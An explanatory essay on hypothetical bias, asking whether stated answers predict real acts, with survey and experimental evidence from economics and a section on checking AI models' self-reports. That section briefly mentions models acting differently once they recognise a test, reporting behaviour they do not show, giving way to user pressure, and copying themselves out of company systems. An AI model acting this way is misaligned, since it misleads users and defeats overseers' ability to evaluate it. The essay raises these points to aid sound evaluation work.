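# Do hypothetical answers predict real behaviour? Survey validity checks and their use on AI self-reports

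## What it means for an answer to predict an act

A hypothetical question is about what someone would do in a situation they are not in. Economists ask investors and households such questions, marketing researchers ask shoppers, and doctors ask patients. The answers are useful only if they have some relation to what people later do, and economists have disagreed since the 1940s about how close that relation is. Researchers now ask similar questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and face the same difficulty.

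Suppose an investor fills in a risk questionnaire and ticks the box for keeping all their shares if the market falls by 30%. Two years later it does, and the investor either keeps the shares or sells. Or suppose a researcher asks a language model whether it would give up a correct answer if a user insisted it was wrong, and the model replies that it would not. The researcher then opens a fresh conversation, asks a factual question, gets the right answer and objects to it several times, more sharply each time. The model either keeps its answer or drops it.

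A *hypothetical answer* is what a person or model says it would do in a described situation when nothing depends on the answer, like the tick in the box and the model's assurance. A *real act* is the behaviour, with real consequences, against which a researcher checks that answer, like the sale of the shares and the model giving up its correct answer. *Hypothetical bias* is a systematic difference in level between hypothetical answers and real acts. The economist Colin Camerer, in Marginal Revolution University's *Neuroeconomics and Shopping*, illustrates it with a product that 70% of people say they will buy but 45% actually buy. Because the difference must be systematic, a survey in which as many people err upwards as downwards has no hypothetical bias, however many of them are wrong.

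Economists distinguish a *stated preference*, which a person reports in words, from a *revealed preference*, which an observer infers from the person's choices. (Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles, on the economics site VoxEU, use "reported" instead of "stated".) Inferences from choices can also be wrong. An investor who sells in a crash may have panicked, or may have needed the cash after losing their job.

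### The objection that the subject cannot know

*On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) describes how the psychologist L. L. Thurstone tried in 1931 to measure one person's tastes by asking a long series of questions about hats, coats and shoes. The subject had to say, for example, whether they would prefer eight hats and eight shoes or six hats and nine shoes. Thurstone used the answers to estimate how the subject would trade hats against shoes and hats against coats. He then derived a curve for shoes against coats from those estimates, and it closely fitted the subject's answers about that pair.

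W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman attacked Thurstone's experiment in 1942. They wrote of answers to hypothetical questions: "The responses are valueless because the subject cannot know how he would react." They added that a subject in this position would, in good faith, make the answers systematic, and so produce results that looked plausible but were spurious. Thurstone had forecast answers from other answers, and consistency among hypothetical answers is no evidence about acts. A subject who applied one simple rule to every question would have produced the same fit, and might have behaved quite differently in a shop with their own money.

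Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* that the critique did much to persuade leading experimenters to attach real stakes to their subjects' choices, and that most did so by the end of the 1950s. In 1951, Rousseas and Hart had people choose between breakfasts of eggs and bacon and required them to eat all of what they chose. In the same year, Mosteller and Nogee offered gambles for real money, estimated from each subject's choices how much that subject valued extra income, and used the estimates to predict the subject's later choices among more complicated gambles. They judged the predictions right in general direction but less good than they had hoped. Even real choices, then, predict later real choices imperfectly, so it would be unreasonable to hold hypothetical answers to a higher standard.

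Calling hypothetical answers "valueless" was also too strong, because they can reveal something true about how people choose. In 1953 Maurice Allais asked people to choose between imaginary prizes of up to 500 million francs, sums that no laboratory could pay. Many preferred a certain 100 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also preferred a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million. Holding both preferences violates the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Roth notes that experimenters later reproduced the pattern with real choices over much smaller sums.

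The objection is more usable when broken into parts. Parker and Souleles (2017), in *Reported Effects vs. Revealed-Preference Estimates*, ask whether respondents fully understand the scenario, whether they work out their own behaviour accurately, and whether they answer honestly. Wallis and Friedman had doubts about the second step. Parker and Souleles argue that this step is easier when the question concerns a past choice, because respondents have been in the situation and only have to imagine it without one element.

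### Why researchers ask anyway

Observing behaviour also has limits. An economist can measure a policy's effect from behaviour only if people's circumstances differed in a suitable way and someone recorded what they did, and often neither condition is met. In a questionnaire, the economist can change one circumstance and keep everything else fixed, which seldom happens in real life.

Some situations have not happened yet, as when a company wants to know how a new product will sell before it builds the factory. Others have no market in which anyone could reveal a preference, so governments use surveys to put a money value on clean air or on preventing an oil spill. Others would be cruel or dangerous to stage. *Differences in Behavior and Brain Activity during Hypothetical and Real Choices* (Camerer and Mobbs, 2017) reviews the use of imagined choices in brain research. A University of Cambridge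 blog post about the review, *Hypothetical and Real*, quotes the kinds of choice that the two researchers concede an experiment cannot make real, including highly rewarding, highly aversive and morally charged choices, and ones whose results lie far in the future.

Researchers most need hypothetical answers when they cannot observe the act, but then they cannot check the answers against it. They can instead check answers in situations where they can observe the act, and assume that the result holds in situations where they cannot. This assumption is weaker the less the two kinds of situation resemble each other.

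### Level, ordering and forecast

"People's answers predict their behaviour" can mean at least three things, and an experiment with disgusting food shows how they differ. Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, showed 27 people pictures of 50 foods, including pigs' feet, canned oysters and a large dollop of wasabi, and asked how much they would pay, from $0 to $4, to avoid eating each one. In one block of trials the subjects only imagined that their bids would count, and in the next block the bids did count. At the end, a computer picked one trial and a random price. Subjects whose bid matched or beat the price paid that price and avoided the food, while the others had to eat two or three spoonfuls of it. The bid affected whether subjects paid but not how much, so they gained nothing by bidding less than avoiding the food was worth to them.

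In one sense, an answer predicts an act if the *level* is right, meaning that people do as much of the thing as they say they would. Here the level was wrong, because the average hypothetical bid was $1.63 and the average real bid was $1.92, about 18% higher. The *visual check* is to plot answers and acts together and compare their level, spread and shape. If each food is a point, with its hypothetical bid on one axis and its real bid on the other, correct answers lie along the 45-degree line where the two are equal. Nearly all the foods lay on the side where real bids were higher.

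Prediction can also mean that the *ordering* is right. People who say they would do more then actually do more or, as here, the foods people say they would pay most to avoid are the ones they do pay most to avoid. The *correlational check* tests this. A correlation of 1 means that the points fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. The correlation between average hypothetical and average real bids was 0.91 across the 50 foods and 0.74 across the 27 people, so the hypothetical bids matched the real ordering better for foods than for people. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the bids, so adding 30 cents to every bid would leave it unchanged.

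The answers may also support a *forecast* of acts that nobody has yet seen, and the *predictive check* consists of making such forecasts and scoring them. Kang and Camerer fitted a line to their data:

real bid = 0.96 × hypothetical bid + $0.35

For a new food with an average hypothetical bid of $2.00, the line gives a real bid of about $2.27. A forecaster can correct a biased answer this way if the bias is stable. But the line was fitted to the same 50 foods it describes, so testing it as a forecast would require foods or people not used in the fitting.

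We group the claims into three, each with its own check, for practical reasons, and other divisions are possible. The grouping helps prevent evidence for one claim from being mistaken for evidence for another. Suppose 30 of 100 investors say they would sell in a crash, and 30 do sell. The answers predict the level of selling perfectly. But if only nine people are in both groups, that is the overlap expected by chance, and the answers don't help predict who will sell.

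Economists have studied the level most closely. Fitzgerald cites a review of 36 studies, 26 of which found that hypothetical stakes shifted the typical result of at least one measure. In another review, of 35 studies of what people will pay, 16 found a statistically significant bias and only two found none. For surveys about public goods such as environmental services, pooled estimates of the overstatement run from 35% to 200%. Some recent experiments have found no significant difference on other measures. Because the results vary so widely, a correction learned from one kind of question is a poor guide to the next.

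Fitzgerald argues that researchers often care less about the level of an outcome than about how much a change in the situation alters it. Suppose shoppers say they would pay $5 for a food but actually pay $4, and that a label promising sustainable production raises the stated figure to $7 and the real one to $4.20. The label adds $2 to the stated figure but only 20 cents to the real one, and that error can't be worked out from the $1 bias on the unlabelled food. When Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that varied both the stakes and some other feature, the bias in the level and the bias in the effect sometimes had opposite signs.

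### Why people's answers and acts differ

Camerer and Mobbs define real behaviour as a binding commitment with consequences, such as buying a watch, harming another person or running from danger. They report some evidence that behaviour and brain activity differ between hypothetical and real choices of a social, moral or economic kind. They conclude that imagined choices often give an incomplete picture of the brain circuits at work in real ones.

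One explanation is the *hot-cold empathy gap*, which is the tendency of people in a calm state to underestimate how strongly hunger, fear, craving or disgust will move them once they feel it. Smokers who aren't craving a cigarette underestimate how much they will value one when they are. Kang and Camerer used this idea to work out which direction hypothetical bias should take. The amount a person will pay to avoid a nasty food rises with disgust and falls with the unpleasantness of parting with money. Someone who only imagines the choice probably underestimates both, so hypothetical bids will be too low if the error about disgust has the larger effect, and too high if the error about parting with money does. The bids were too low. With desirable goods, people probably overestimate the pleasure and underestimate the cost, and both errors inflate the answer, so hypothetical bias has no fixed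 direction.

The brain scans fit this account but do not prove it. Activity in a frontal region that researchers associate with valuation, and in the amygdala, which responds to threat, changed steadily with the size of the bid in the real trials but not in the hypothetical ones. But the real block always came second, after every subject had seen every food twice, once when rating its familiarity and once in the hypothetical block. Kang and Camerer also call their interpretation of the amygdala result speculative, since the strongest responses occurred with the least disgusting foods.

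Missing detail in the question also causes part of the gap between answers and behaviour. *What we say and what we do*, a pair of studies on moral decisions, found that real choices could dramatically contradict hypothetical ones. As the experimenters described the scenario more fully, leaving subjects less to fill in for themselves, the answers moved step by step towards the real behaviour.

Hypothetical answers can fail to predict the ordering as well as the level. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* reports an experiment in which participants had to decide whether to give one mouse an electric shock or let five other mice receive it, without knowing that the shock was fake. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision. The contrast with the correlation of 0.91 for foods is smaller than it looks, because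 each food's bid was an average over 27 people, which cancels much of the individual noise, while each participant in the mouse experiment made a single choice.

### Asking a language model

A language model is a network of numerical weights that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Usually, a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the pick is random, the same question can get different answers, and one early word can change the rest of a reply. Researchers therefore ask the same question many times and measure how often each answer occurs. For example, when asked whether it would keep to a correct answer under pressure, a model might answer yes in 95 of 100 replies, but then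 keep to it in 70 of 100 conversations.

The 70 comes from a *behavioural evaluation*, a test in which researchers repeatedly put a model into a constructed situation and count how often it does a certain thing. In a test of giving way under pressure, the hypothetical answer and the act are both text, but the model describes a conversation when it answers and takes part in one when it acts.

Developers would like to rely on models' descriptions of what they would do, because people use models in far more situations than any developer can try out in advance. Some of those situations would be reckless to stage for real, such as giving a model an open route to copy itself out of the company's computers. Others would take months or depend on events that have not occurred. Developers can simulate these situations, but a good simulation takes work, whereas asking a question takes seconds. A model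 may also recognise a simulation as a test and behave differently from the way it behaves in use.

Only some of the reasons for doubting people's answers apply to a model. Disgust and the pain of paying have no obvious counterpart in a program that answers questions about conversations. Missing detail is still a problem, because a one-line description of "pressure from a user" leaves out most of the context the model will have when the pressure comes. Wallis and Friedman's objection also applies. The human writing a model is trained on includes many accounts of how a reliable assistant behaves, and the model can use them to give a fluent, consistent answer even if that answer doesn't match how it behaves.

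## Choosing the hypothetical question and the real act to compare

The visual, correlational and predictive checks all compare hypothetical answers with real acts, and a poor choice of either can create a gap that has nothing to do with the question being hypothetical. For example, if students answer and employers act, the gap may only reflect differences between the two groups. Petzold and Wolbring, in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, describe an ideal comparison in which the people, the situation and whatever the researcher varies are the same, and the only difference is whether the outcome is an answer or an act. Researchers rarely achieve all of this at once, because making the two sides more alike in one respect often makes them less alike in another.

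### The same people or two groups

A researcher can ask people what they would do and then observe what the same people do, as Kang and Camerer did with 27 subjects and 50 foods. Only this design can show whether people who say they would do more actually do more, because it records both an answer and an act from each person. It also needs fewer people, because differences between people don't affect the comparison.

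Answering a hypothetical question can change what people later do. Someone who has told a researcher that they would give to charity may then give to stay consistent. The question may also remind people to do something they would otherwise have forgotten, such as returning a form. In both cases, the answers will match behaviour more closely than they would if asking had no effect on it.

Researchers avoid this by randomly assigning people either to answer the hypothetical question or to face the real situation. Petzold and Wolbring did this with 280 students at the University of Mannheim. Half saw a picture of an email, plainly meant for somebody else, announcing a scholarship that the recipient had to accept within a month. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to tell the sender about the mistake. The other half received the email itself, without knowing that it was part of a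 study. About 66.5% of the answers were a 10, but only 37.9% of the students who were sent the email told the sender about the mistake. Counting an 8 or a 9 as a yes would have widened the gap. Any emails lost in spam folders would have made the gap look wider than it was.

The email came in several versions. Offering a full scholarship of €897 a month, instead of €100 a month for books, raised the rate of real replies by about 20 percentage points and also raised the stated likelihood of replying. Whether the intended recipient had a German or an Arabic name made no significant difference to either. Students therefore overstated how often they would reply, but the scholarship amount affected their answers in the same direction as it affected real replies. With 140 people in each group, the study was too small to show whether the effects on answers and real replies were equal in size. It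 also could not show whether the students who said they would reply were the ones who would have done so, because no student was tested both ways.

### Choosing the act

Paid laboratory choices give the researcher the most control. In *The Preference Survey Module*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) used them to select survey questions about risk, patience, trust and similar traits. Their subjects chose, for example, between a lottery and a series of safe payments, and earned €64 on average over two sessions. Everyone faced the same options, whereas a person's savings or career may depend on much besides the trait being measured. But the sums are small, and subjects know they are in an experiment.

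Bank and brokerage records capture larger decisions that people made for their own reasons, so some researchers use them to check investors' answers. But the records don't give the reason for a sale, and one broker's records don't show what the investor did through another.

A vote, a market crash or a change in the law puts many people in the same situation at once, with real stakes and no experimenter. But the researcher can't choose when the event happens or what people know at the time, and usually has to fit the hypothetical question to the event afterwards.

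Sometimes the "real" side of a comparison is a reported feeling rather than an act. *Assessing Measurement Error in Hypothetical Questions* (Kaderabek and Sinibaldi, 2022) describes a trial of a new questionnaire for Americans with doctorates, which came already filled in with each person's previous answers. Of those who used it, 72% said they were very comfortable with this. Of those who used the old version and had to imagine the new one, 50% said they would have been. The second group underestimated how comfortable they would be, but neither figure measures behaviour.

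### Which comes first, and how long to wait

Falk and colleagues had 409 students attend two sessions a week apart, and asked about each trait in one session and tested it in the other. About half the students answered the questions on a given trait before making the paid choices, and the rest made the choices first. If answering first makes people choose more in line with their answers, answers and choices should match more closely in the group that answered first.

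After a longer wait, people remember their answer less well, but their circumstances have had more time to change. An investor who said in January that they would hold their shares through a crash may have retired by the time one comes in November. Selling is then a response to a new situation, and the January answer may have been right at the time. Such changes distort the results most when a researcher compares each person's answer with that person's act. In an average over many people, changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

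If researchers observe the real act before asking the hypothetical question, the question can't influence the act, but people may answer from memory or with new suspicions. Forster and Neugebauer (2024) took this risk in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, a study of German employers. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications for real apprenticeships and recorded which ones led to an invitation. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to complete an online survey about hiring, and 480 did. Each judged eight applicants whom the survey openly described as fictitious.

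Employers invited similar shares of applicants in the field (54%) and in the survey (59%). But a Turkish name lowered the chance of a real invitation by seven percentage points and made no difference in the survey. A wish to appear unprejudiced could explain that difference, but it would not explain why the survey showed a five-point penalty for applicants who had dropped out of university when the real invitations showed none. A Turkish name also made no difference among respondents who took longer over the survey, or among those with little tendency to give socially approved answers.

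Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, objects that the survey and the field test differed in far more than their stakes. The survey used different names and photographs, shorter letters, and a wider range of school grades and family backgrounds. Only 8% of the survey's applicants matched those in the field test on grades, background and education. The employers had also dealt with a fake applicant eight weeks before the survey, and many had sent an invitation that the applicant did not take up.

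In *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* (2025), Forster and Neugebauer reply that employers would have recognised identical applicants, and that a survey with eight complete applications would overwhelm anyone. They consider it a stronger test to use the same employers than to split them into two groups, but this forced them to change the materials. Pickett is right that the materials could have caused the mismatch, so the study can't establish that such surveys are unsuited to research on hiring. But Pickett doesn't show that the materials did cause it. Forster and Neugebauer also cite an earlier comparison, by Wulff and Villadsen, that found ethnic discrimination in real hiring and none in a survey.

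### What makes answers and acts agree

Hayes, Hudek and colleagues (2020), in *When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours?*, searched several fields for factors that affect how well hypothetical decisions match real ones. They screened 2,444 articles, kept 68 and identified 27 factors. They noted whether each factor was based on a review of several studies, data from one study or a related set, or a hypothesis without data.

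Two of the factors concern matching. Answers should agree better with acts when the people who answer resemble the people who act (matched samples), and when the question resembles the real decision in content and presentation (matched procedures). Hayes and colleagues cite four empirical studies for matched samples, and five reviews and 11 empirical studies for matched procedures. Some of the work on procedures is about how much less people value a reward they have to wait for. Hypothetical and real choices about delayed rewards generally agree, and they agree better when the wait is the same in both. But much of the literature on matching discusses agreement only indirectly, and the reviewers found few specific tests. They included both factors because they judged them central, so the case for matching rests partly on argument.

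Two other factors have thin empirical support. One study suggests that answers are closer to acts when the question asks what the respondent would do than when it asks what somebody else should do. Another suggests that they are closer when the decision involves people the respondent knows (personal relevance). Real consequences have firmer support, from six reviews and five empirical studies, though adding them makes the question less hypothetical. Only one of the 27 factors, a person's style of thinking, rests on a hypothesis alone.

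The data supporting a factor may still be poor. Hayes and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, and they counted a decision as real if the study described it that way, even if the only stake was a payment of a few dollars. Hardly any studies have tested how the factors interact. The reviewers therefore offer their list as hypotheses to test rather than instructions to follow.

### The Swiss naturalisation votes

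One of the four studies behind the advice to match samples compared survey answers with votes on whether particular immigrants should become Swiss citizens. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided citizenship applications by referendum. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and voted on each one by secret ballot, and applicants with more yes than no votes became citizens. For *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013) used local archives to collect the leaflets and results of 2,400 of these votes, held in 44 municipalities between 1970 and 2003.

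The voters were not taking part in a study, so they had no experimenter to please, unlike the subjects of a paid experiment. They didn't have to justify their votes, and the outcome gave or denied a neighbour the right to vote and to stay permanently. The leaflets show what official information the voters had, which is often hard to establish for natural events. Some voters will have known an applicant personally, but Hainmueller and Hangartner's tests indicate that this did not produce their main results.

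Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto's *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015) reports a 2014 survey that asked a random sample of 1,979 citizens from the municipalities that had held such votes about imaginary applicants. The analysis covered respondents aged 30 or over who said they had taken part in the votes. The applicants varied at random in sex, country of origin, age, years in Switzerland, education, command of German and integration.

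Each respondent received one of five survey designs at random. A *vignette* describes an applicant in a short paragraph, as the leaflets did, and a *conjoint* lists the same features in a table. In the first four designs, respondents saw vignettes or conjoints, singly or in pairs, and accepted or rejected each applicant. In the fifth, they saw two applicants in a table and had to choose one. Students and staff at a university in Zurich later completed this forced-choice design.

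The researchers then estimated how much each of 21 differences between applicants, such as coming from Turkey instead of the Netherlands, changed the rejection rate in the votes and in each survey. The errors in the table below are the gaps between the survey and vote estimates, in percentage points. For the last column, they used each survey's estimates to predict the real applicants' results, and correlated these predictions with the actual share of no votes. Predictions based on the vote estimates have a correlation of 0.58.

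| Survey design | Mean error | Largest error | Correlation with real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.34 |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 0.29 |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 0.29 |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.26 |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.13 |

The paired conjoint came closest to the real votes on every measure. In those votes, origin mattered far more than anything else. Rejection rates were 15 to 19 percentage points higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from the Netherlands. The paired conjoint reproduced this penalty almost exactly, more than ten years after the last vote. Other surveys suggest that attitudes to immigration in these municipalities had changed little in the meantime. The single vignette showed no statistically significant effect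 of origin.

The mean errors are less impressive than they look, because most of the 21 effects were small in the real votes. If every respondent had accepted every applicant, the survey would have shown no effects and missed the penalties for Turkey and three groups from the former Yugoslavia by 15 to 19 points each. Its mean error across all 21 effects would still have been only about 3 or 4 points, no worse than the single vignette's. The paired conjoint's success with the large origin penalty is better evidence for it than its mean error of 2 points.

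Even the paired conjoint got the level wrong, predicting a rejection rate of about 21% when the real rate was 37%. The German hiring survey did the opposite, getting the level nearly right but the effects wrong. A survey can therefore get one right without getting the other right.

The single vignette did surprisingly badly, given that it looked most like the leaflets. Hainmueller and colleagues think respondents paid less attention to it. In the single-vignette group, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant, compared with 56% in the paired-conjoint group, and people who accept everyone reveal nothing about what sways them. Seeing two applicants side by side may encourage people to compare them. But the paired groups also judged 20 applicants instead of 10, which alone makes accepting all of them less likely. Whatever the cause, a question that looks like a real decision may not get people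 to think as they would when making it.

The university sample shows how much the choice of respondents matters. Under the same forced-choice design, its respondents did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav applicants but substantially penalised German and Austrian ones. A researcher with only that sample would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Swiss voters.

Petzold and Wolbring suggest that people's answers best match what they do when they feel little social pressure to answer in a certain way, or when doing the approved thing requires little sacrifice. They count the Swiss votes as a case of little pressure. But Hainmueller and colleagues call naturalisation a sensitive topic on which respondents might well hide their prejudices. The rule is hard to apply in advance if researchers disagree about a case whose result they already know.

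### Questions to ask of a claimed validation

- Did the same people answer and act? If not, did chance decide who did which, or could the two groups have differed from the start?
- Did the people who acted know that they were in a study?
- Is the "real act" something people did, and did it cost them enough to matter? A second questionnaire is not an act, and a choice over a few dollars may be a poor guide to one over a year's savings.
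- Did the question contain the information people had when they acted, and did respondents pay attention to it?
- Which came first, the answer or the act, and what could have changed in between?
- Does the claimed success concern the level, the ordering of people, or the effect of changing the situation? The Swiss ballots were secret, so they can't show whether the individuals who rejected an applicant in the survey had voted no.
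- What score would a survey get if its respondents ignored the question?
- How much does the tested situation resemble the one in which somebody now wants to rely on the answers?

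## Plotting hypothetical answers against real acts

Once a researcher has matched the question to the act, the quickest way to compare answers with behaviour is to plot them, but different plots of the same data can support opposite conclusions. In an invented example, six investors say what percentage of a windfall they would put into shares, and later receive one. The table gives their answers and what they actually do in each of two cases.

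| Investor | Says | Invests, case A | Invests, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 17.5 |

### Three ways to draw the same investors

A *histogram* shows the number of people in each range of values as the height of a bar. Researchers lay the histogram of acts over the histogram of answers and look for a shift to one side, a difference in spread, or a cluster of people at one value. In case A the two histograms are identical, because the six acts are the six answers in a different order. In case B nobody invests more than 30%, though three of the investors said they would. Anyone who saw only the histograms would call A a perfect success and B a failure.

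Histograms don't show who gave which answer. In case A, the investor who said 20% put in 60%, and the one who said 50% put in 20%. On average, what the six investors put in differed from what they had said by 23 percentage points. Guessing 35% for everybody would have been off by only 15.

In case B, all six invested less than they said, but the three who gave the lowest answers also invested the least. An adviser who halved every answer would have missed by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for one who guessed 17.5% for everybody. B's answers therefore carry more information about the individuals than A's do. But to use it, the adviser would have to learn from other investors that people invest about half of what they say.

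A *cumulative curve* shows, for each value, the share of people at or below it. Its shape doesn't depend on the researcher's choice of bar width, as a histogram's does. In case B, at an investment of 30%, the curve for acts has reached 100% and the curve for answers only 50%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between two such curves, here 50 points, to help researchers judge whether chance could easily have produced it. The curves can also show differences that averages miss, for example when some people overstate and others understate by the same amount. But they don't link a person's answer to that person's act either, so in case A they lie on top of each other.

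A *scatter plot*, like the one of disgusting foods, does link each person's answer to their act. Each investor is a point, with the answer on the horizontal axis and the act on the vertical axis. In case A, three points are above the 45-degree line and three are below, in no obvious pattern. In case B, all six are below the line, but they rise from left to right because people who said they would invest more mostly did invest more.

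Scatter plots have limits. If researchers randomly split people into an answering group and an acting group, they can't plot individual people, because each person either answered or acted. They can still plot foods, job applicants or anything else that both groups judged. In a large survey where most people answer in round numbers, hundreds of points may land on the same spot and look like one. A point off the line also doesn't necessarily mean that the person misjudged their own tendencies, because the same person may act differently on different days.

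### Why "no significant difference" is not sameness

Researchers usually follow the plot with a test of whether the average answer differs from the average act. A difference is *statistically significant* if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Researchers assume there is no difference and reject that assumption only if the data fit it badly, which is unlikely when the sample is small or noisy.

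Suppose the answers and acts in case B came from two separate groups of six people. Although the acts are half the answers, a standard test finds no significant difference at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps compatible with the data, runs from −2.5 to 37.5 points. If the same six people supplied both, the test can use the gap between each person's answer and act. The interval then narrows to about 6 to 29 points and excludes zero.

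An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides on the largest gap that would not matter for the purpose at hand, say 5 points either way. The test assumes that the true gap is bigger than this, and the data have to show otherwise. In practice, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval and declares the two averages equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. (The interval is 90% because the test checks each end at the 5% level.)

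With two separate groups of six, both cases fail this test. Case B's interval runs from about 1 to 34 points. Case A's averages are identical, but its interval still runs from about −20 to 20. Even if the averages again came out exactly equal, the researcher would need nearly 80 people in each group to establish equivalence within 5 points. With separate groups of six, the data therefore establish neither a difference nor its absence in either case. A large enough version of case A would pass, but this would show only that the averages agree. The answers would still be useless for telling one investor from another.

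Researchers need to fix the tolerated gap in advance, because anyone who has already seen the interval can choose a gap that just contains it. Choosing well is also hard, because a very small gap makes equivalence hard to detect and a very large one makes the claim of equivalence meaningless (Campbell and Gustafson, *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*). Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, recommends asking independent experts, or people with a stake in the result, to name the smallest gap they would care about.

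Fitzgerald also reproduced the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect, made in 81 articles in five leading economics journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed equivalence tests with a generous tolerance. But Abadie argues in *Statistical Non-Significance in Empirical Economics* that a non-significant result can be more informative than a significant one when the dataset is large and nobody seriously expected an effect of exactly zero. The width of the confidence interval shows whether a study's non-significant result is informative.

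In a study of fairness, *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) asked 1,602 American adults to divide the total earnings of pairs of people between the two, based on features such as age, education, working hours and earnings. About half the respondents knew that one of the people they would see was real, and that one randomly chosen respondent's decision would set this person's pay for a month, at between $500 and $5,700. The two groups' histograms and cumulative curves largely overlapped on all five questions that everyone answered, and did not differ significantly in Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests.

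The average share of earnings that respondents gave to the first person differed between the groups by at most 1.1 percentage points, so the groups look similar on this measure. Their similarity in dollars is less certain. On one question, real stakes changed the average gap between the two people's earnings by $212, from about $2,040. The published p-value implies a 95% interval for that change of roughly −$560 to $980. The result would not have passed an equivalence test with a tolerance of $500.

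### Where the levels agree and where they don't

In a *choice experiment*, people choose between options that differ in several features, often including price. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices of this kind with real or more realistic ones. The results varied by field:

- Of 18 articles on consumer goods, mostly food and drink, 11 found strong evidence of bias.
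- Of 10 on health, seven found little or none.
- The 15 on the environment gave mixed results.
- Of 14 on transport, 12 found significant bias. Neither of the other two involved money.

The good record in health may be partly due to study design. All ten health articles compared the answers and acts of the same people, who may have tried to be consistent. A tally like this also can't distinguish a small gap between answers and acts from a sample too small to detect a larger one.

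Several of the reviewed experiments found that people exaggerate whether they will pay at all, but not how much more they will pay for a better version. In an experiment with beef steaks, hypothetical shoppers were too ready to buy, but showed no significant bias in how much extra they would pay for one steak over another. An experiment with salmon found the same. Three times as many people agreed to donate towards restoring land after a wildfire when the question was hypothetical as when they had to pay. A company can therefore learn more from such answers about which features buyers value than about how many units it will sell.

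Bias is also small in many studies of risk. In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020) gave four standard tasks to 1,727 private investors, finance professionals and students. In one task, investors and professionals decided how much of €24 to put into a gamble that paid back either 2.5 times the stake or nothing. Some participants received only a fixed fee, while others were also paid according to one of their choices. Choices under the two payment schemes did not differ significantly in 10 of the 12 comparisons (four tasks in each of three groups).

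In the other two comparisons, professionals and students took slightly less risk when the money was real, by 0.27 standard deviations. Both differences came from the same task, a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. But Fitzgerald cites a 2021 experiment with this kind of list in which real and hypothetical answers passed an equivalence test. The ten null results don't rule out small gaps either. The sample of professionals gave a 90% chance of detecting a gap of 0.42 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a smaller one.

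*Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2020) measured patience in 119 students in Seville and 721 people in northern Nigeria, randomly assigned to real payment, no payment, or a one-in-ten chance of payment. Each person made 20 choices between a sum of money and a later, usually larger sum, such as €10 today or €12 in a month. In Seville, the paid and unpaid students both chose to wait in an average of 5.6 of the ten choices between today and next month. But with about 40 students in each group, the data are compatible with a true gap of about one choice in either direction.

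The larger Nigerian sample showed no significant difference in averages either. But 65% of the participants took the earlier money in all ten choices between today and next month, and 80% did so in all ten choices between one month and seven months. With so many people never choosing the later money, the averages had little room to differ. A histogram shows this clustering, which a comparison of averages hides. For the longer delays, unpaid choices also varied significantly more from person to person than paid ones did. This fits a survey of 31 studies, cited by Fitzgerald, in which real stakes nearly always reduced the scatter of choices around the values theory predicts. In Seville, though, the paid choices were if anything more spread out. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that the debate over unpaid questions about patience may now be closed, but these data don't support so strong a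 conclusion.

### Why virtue inflates answers

Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter ran an experiment comparing a moral good with a neutral one. Haghani and colleagues report that people who only imagined paying overstated how much they would give to a wildlife campaign, but showed no significant bias for a voucher. The experimenters' explanation is that people enjoy seeing themselves as good. Someone who says they would give €50 to protect wildlife gets that pleasure without paying. A choice between two lotteries offers little chance to look good, so people have less reason to give an answer that differs from what they would do.

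This account also explains why stakes made so little difference in the fairness study. Respondents were dividing other people's money, so a generous choice cost them nothing whether or not it took effect. The account fits patience less well. Hackethal and colleagues list patience with altruism and cooperation among the approved behaviours that hypothetical tasks exaggerate, but the students in Seville showed no sign of exaggerating their patience. People also don't always overrate their own virtue. In another experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe, people cheated less on a real maths task than they had predicted.

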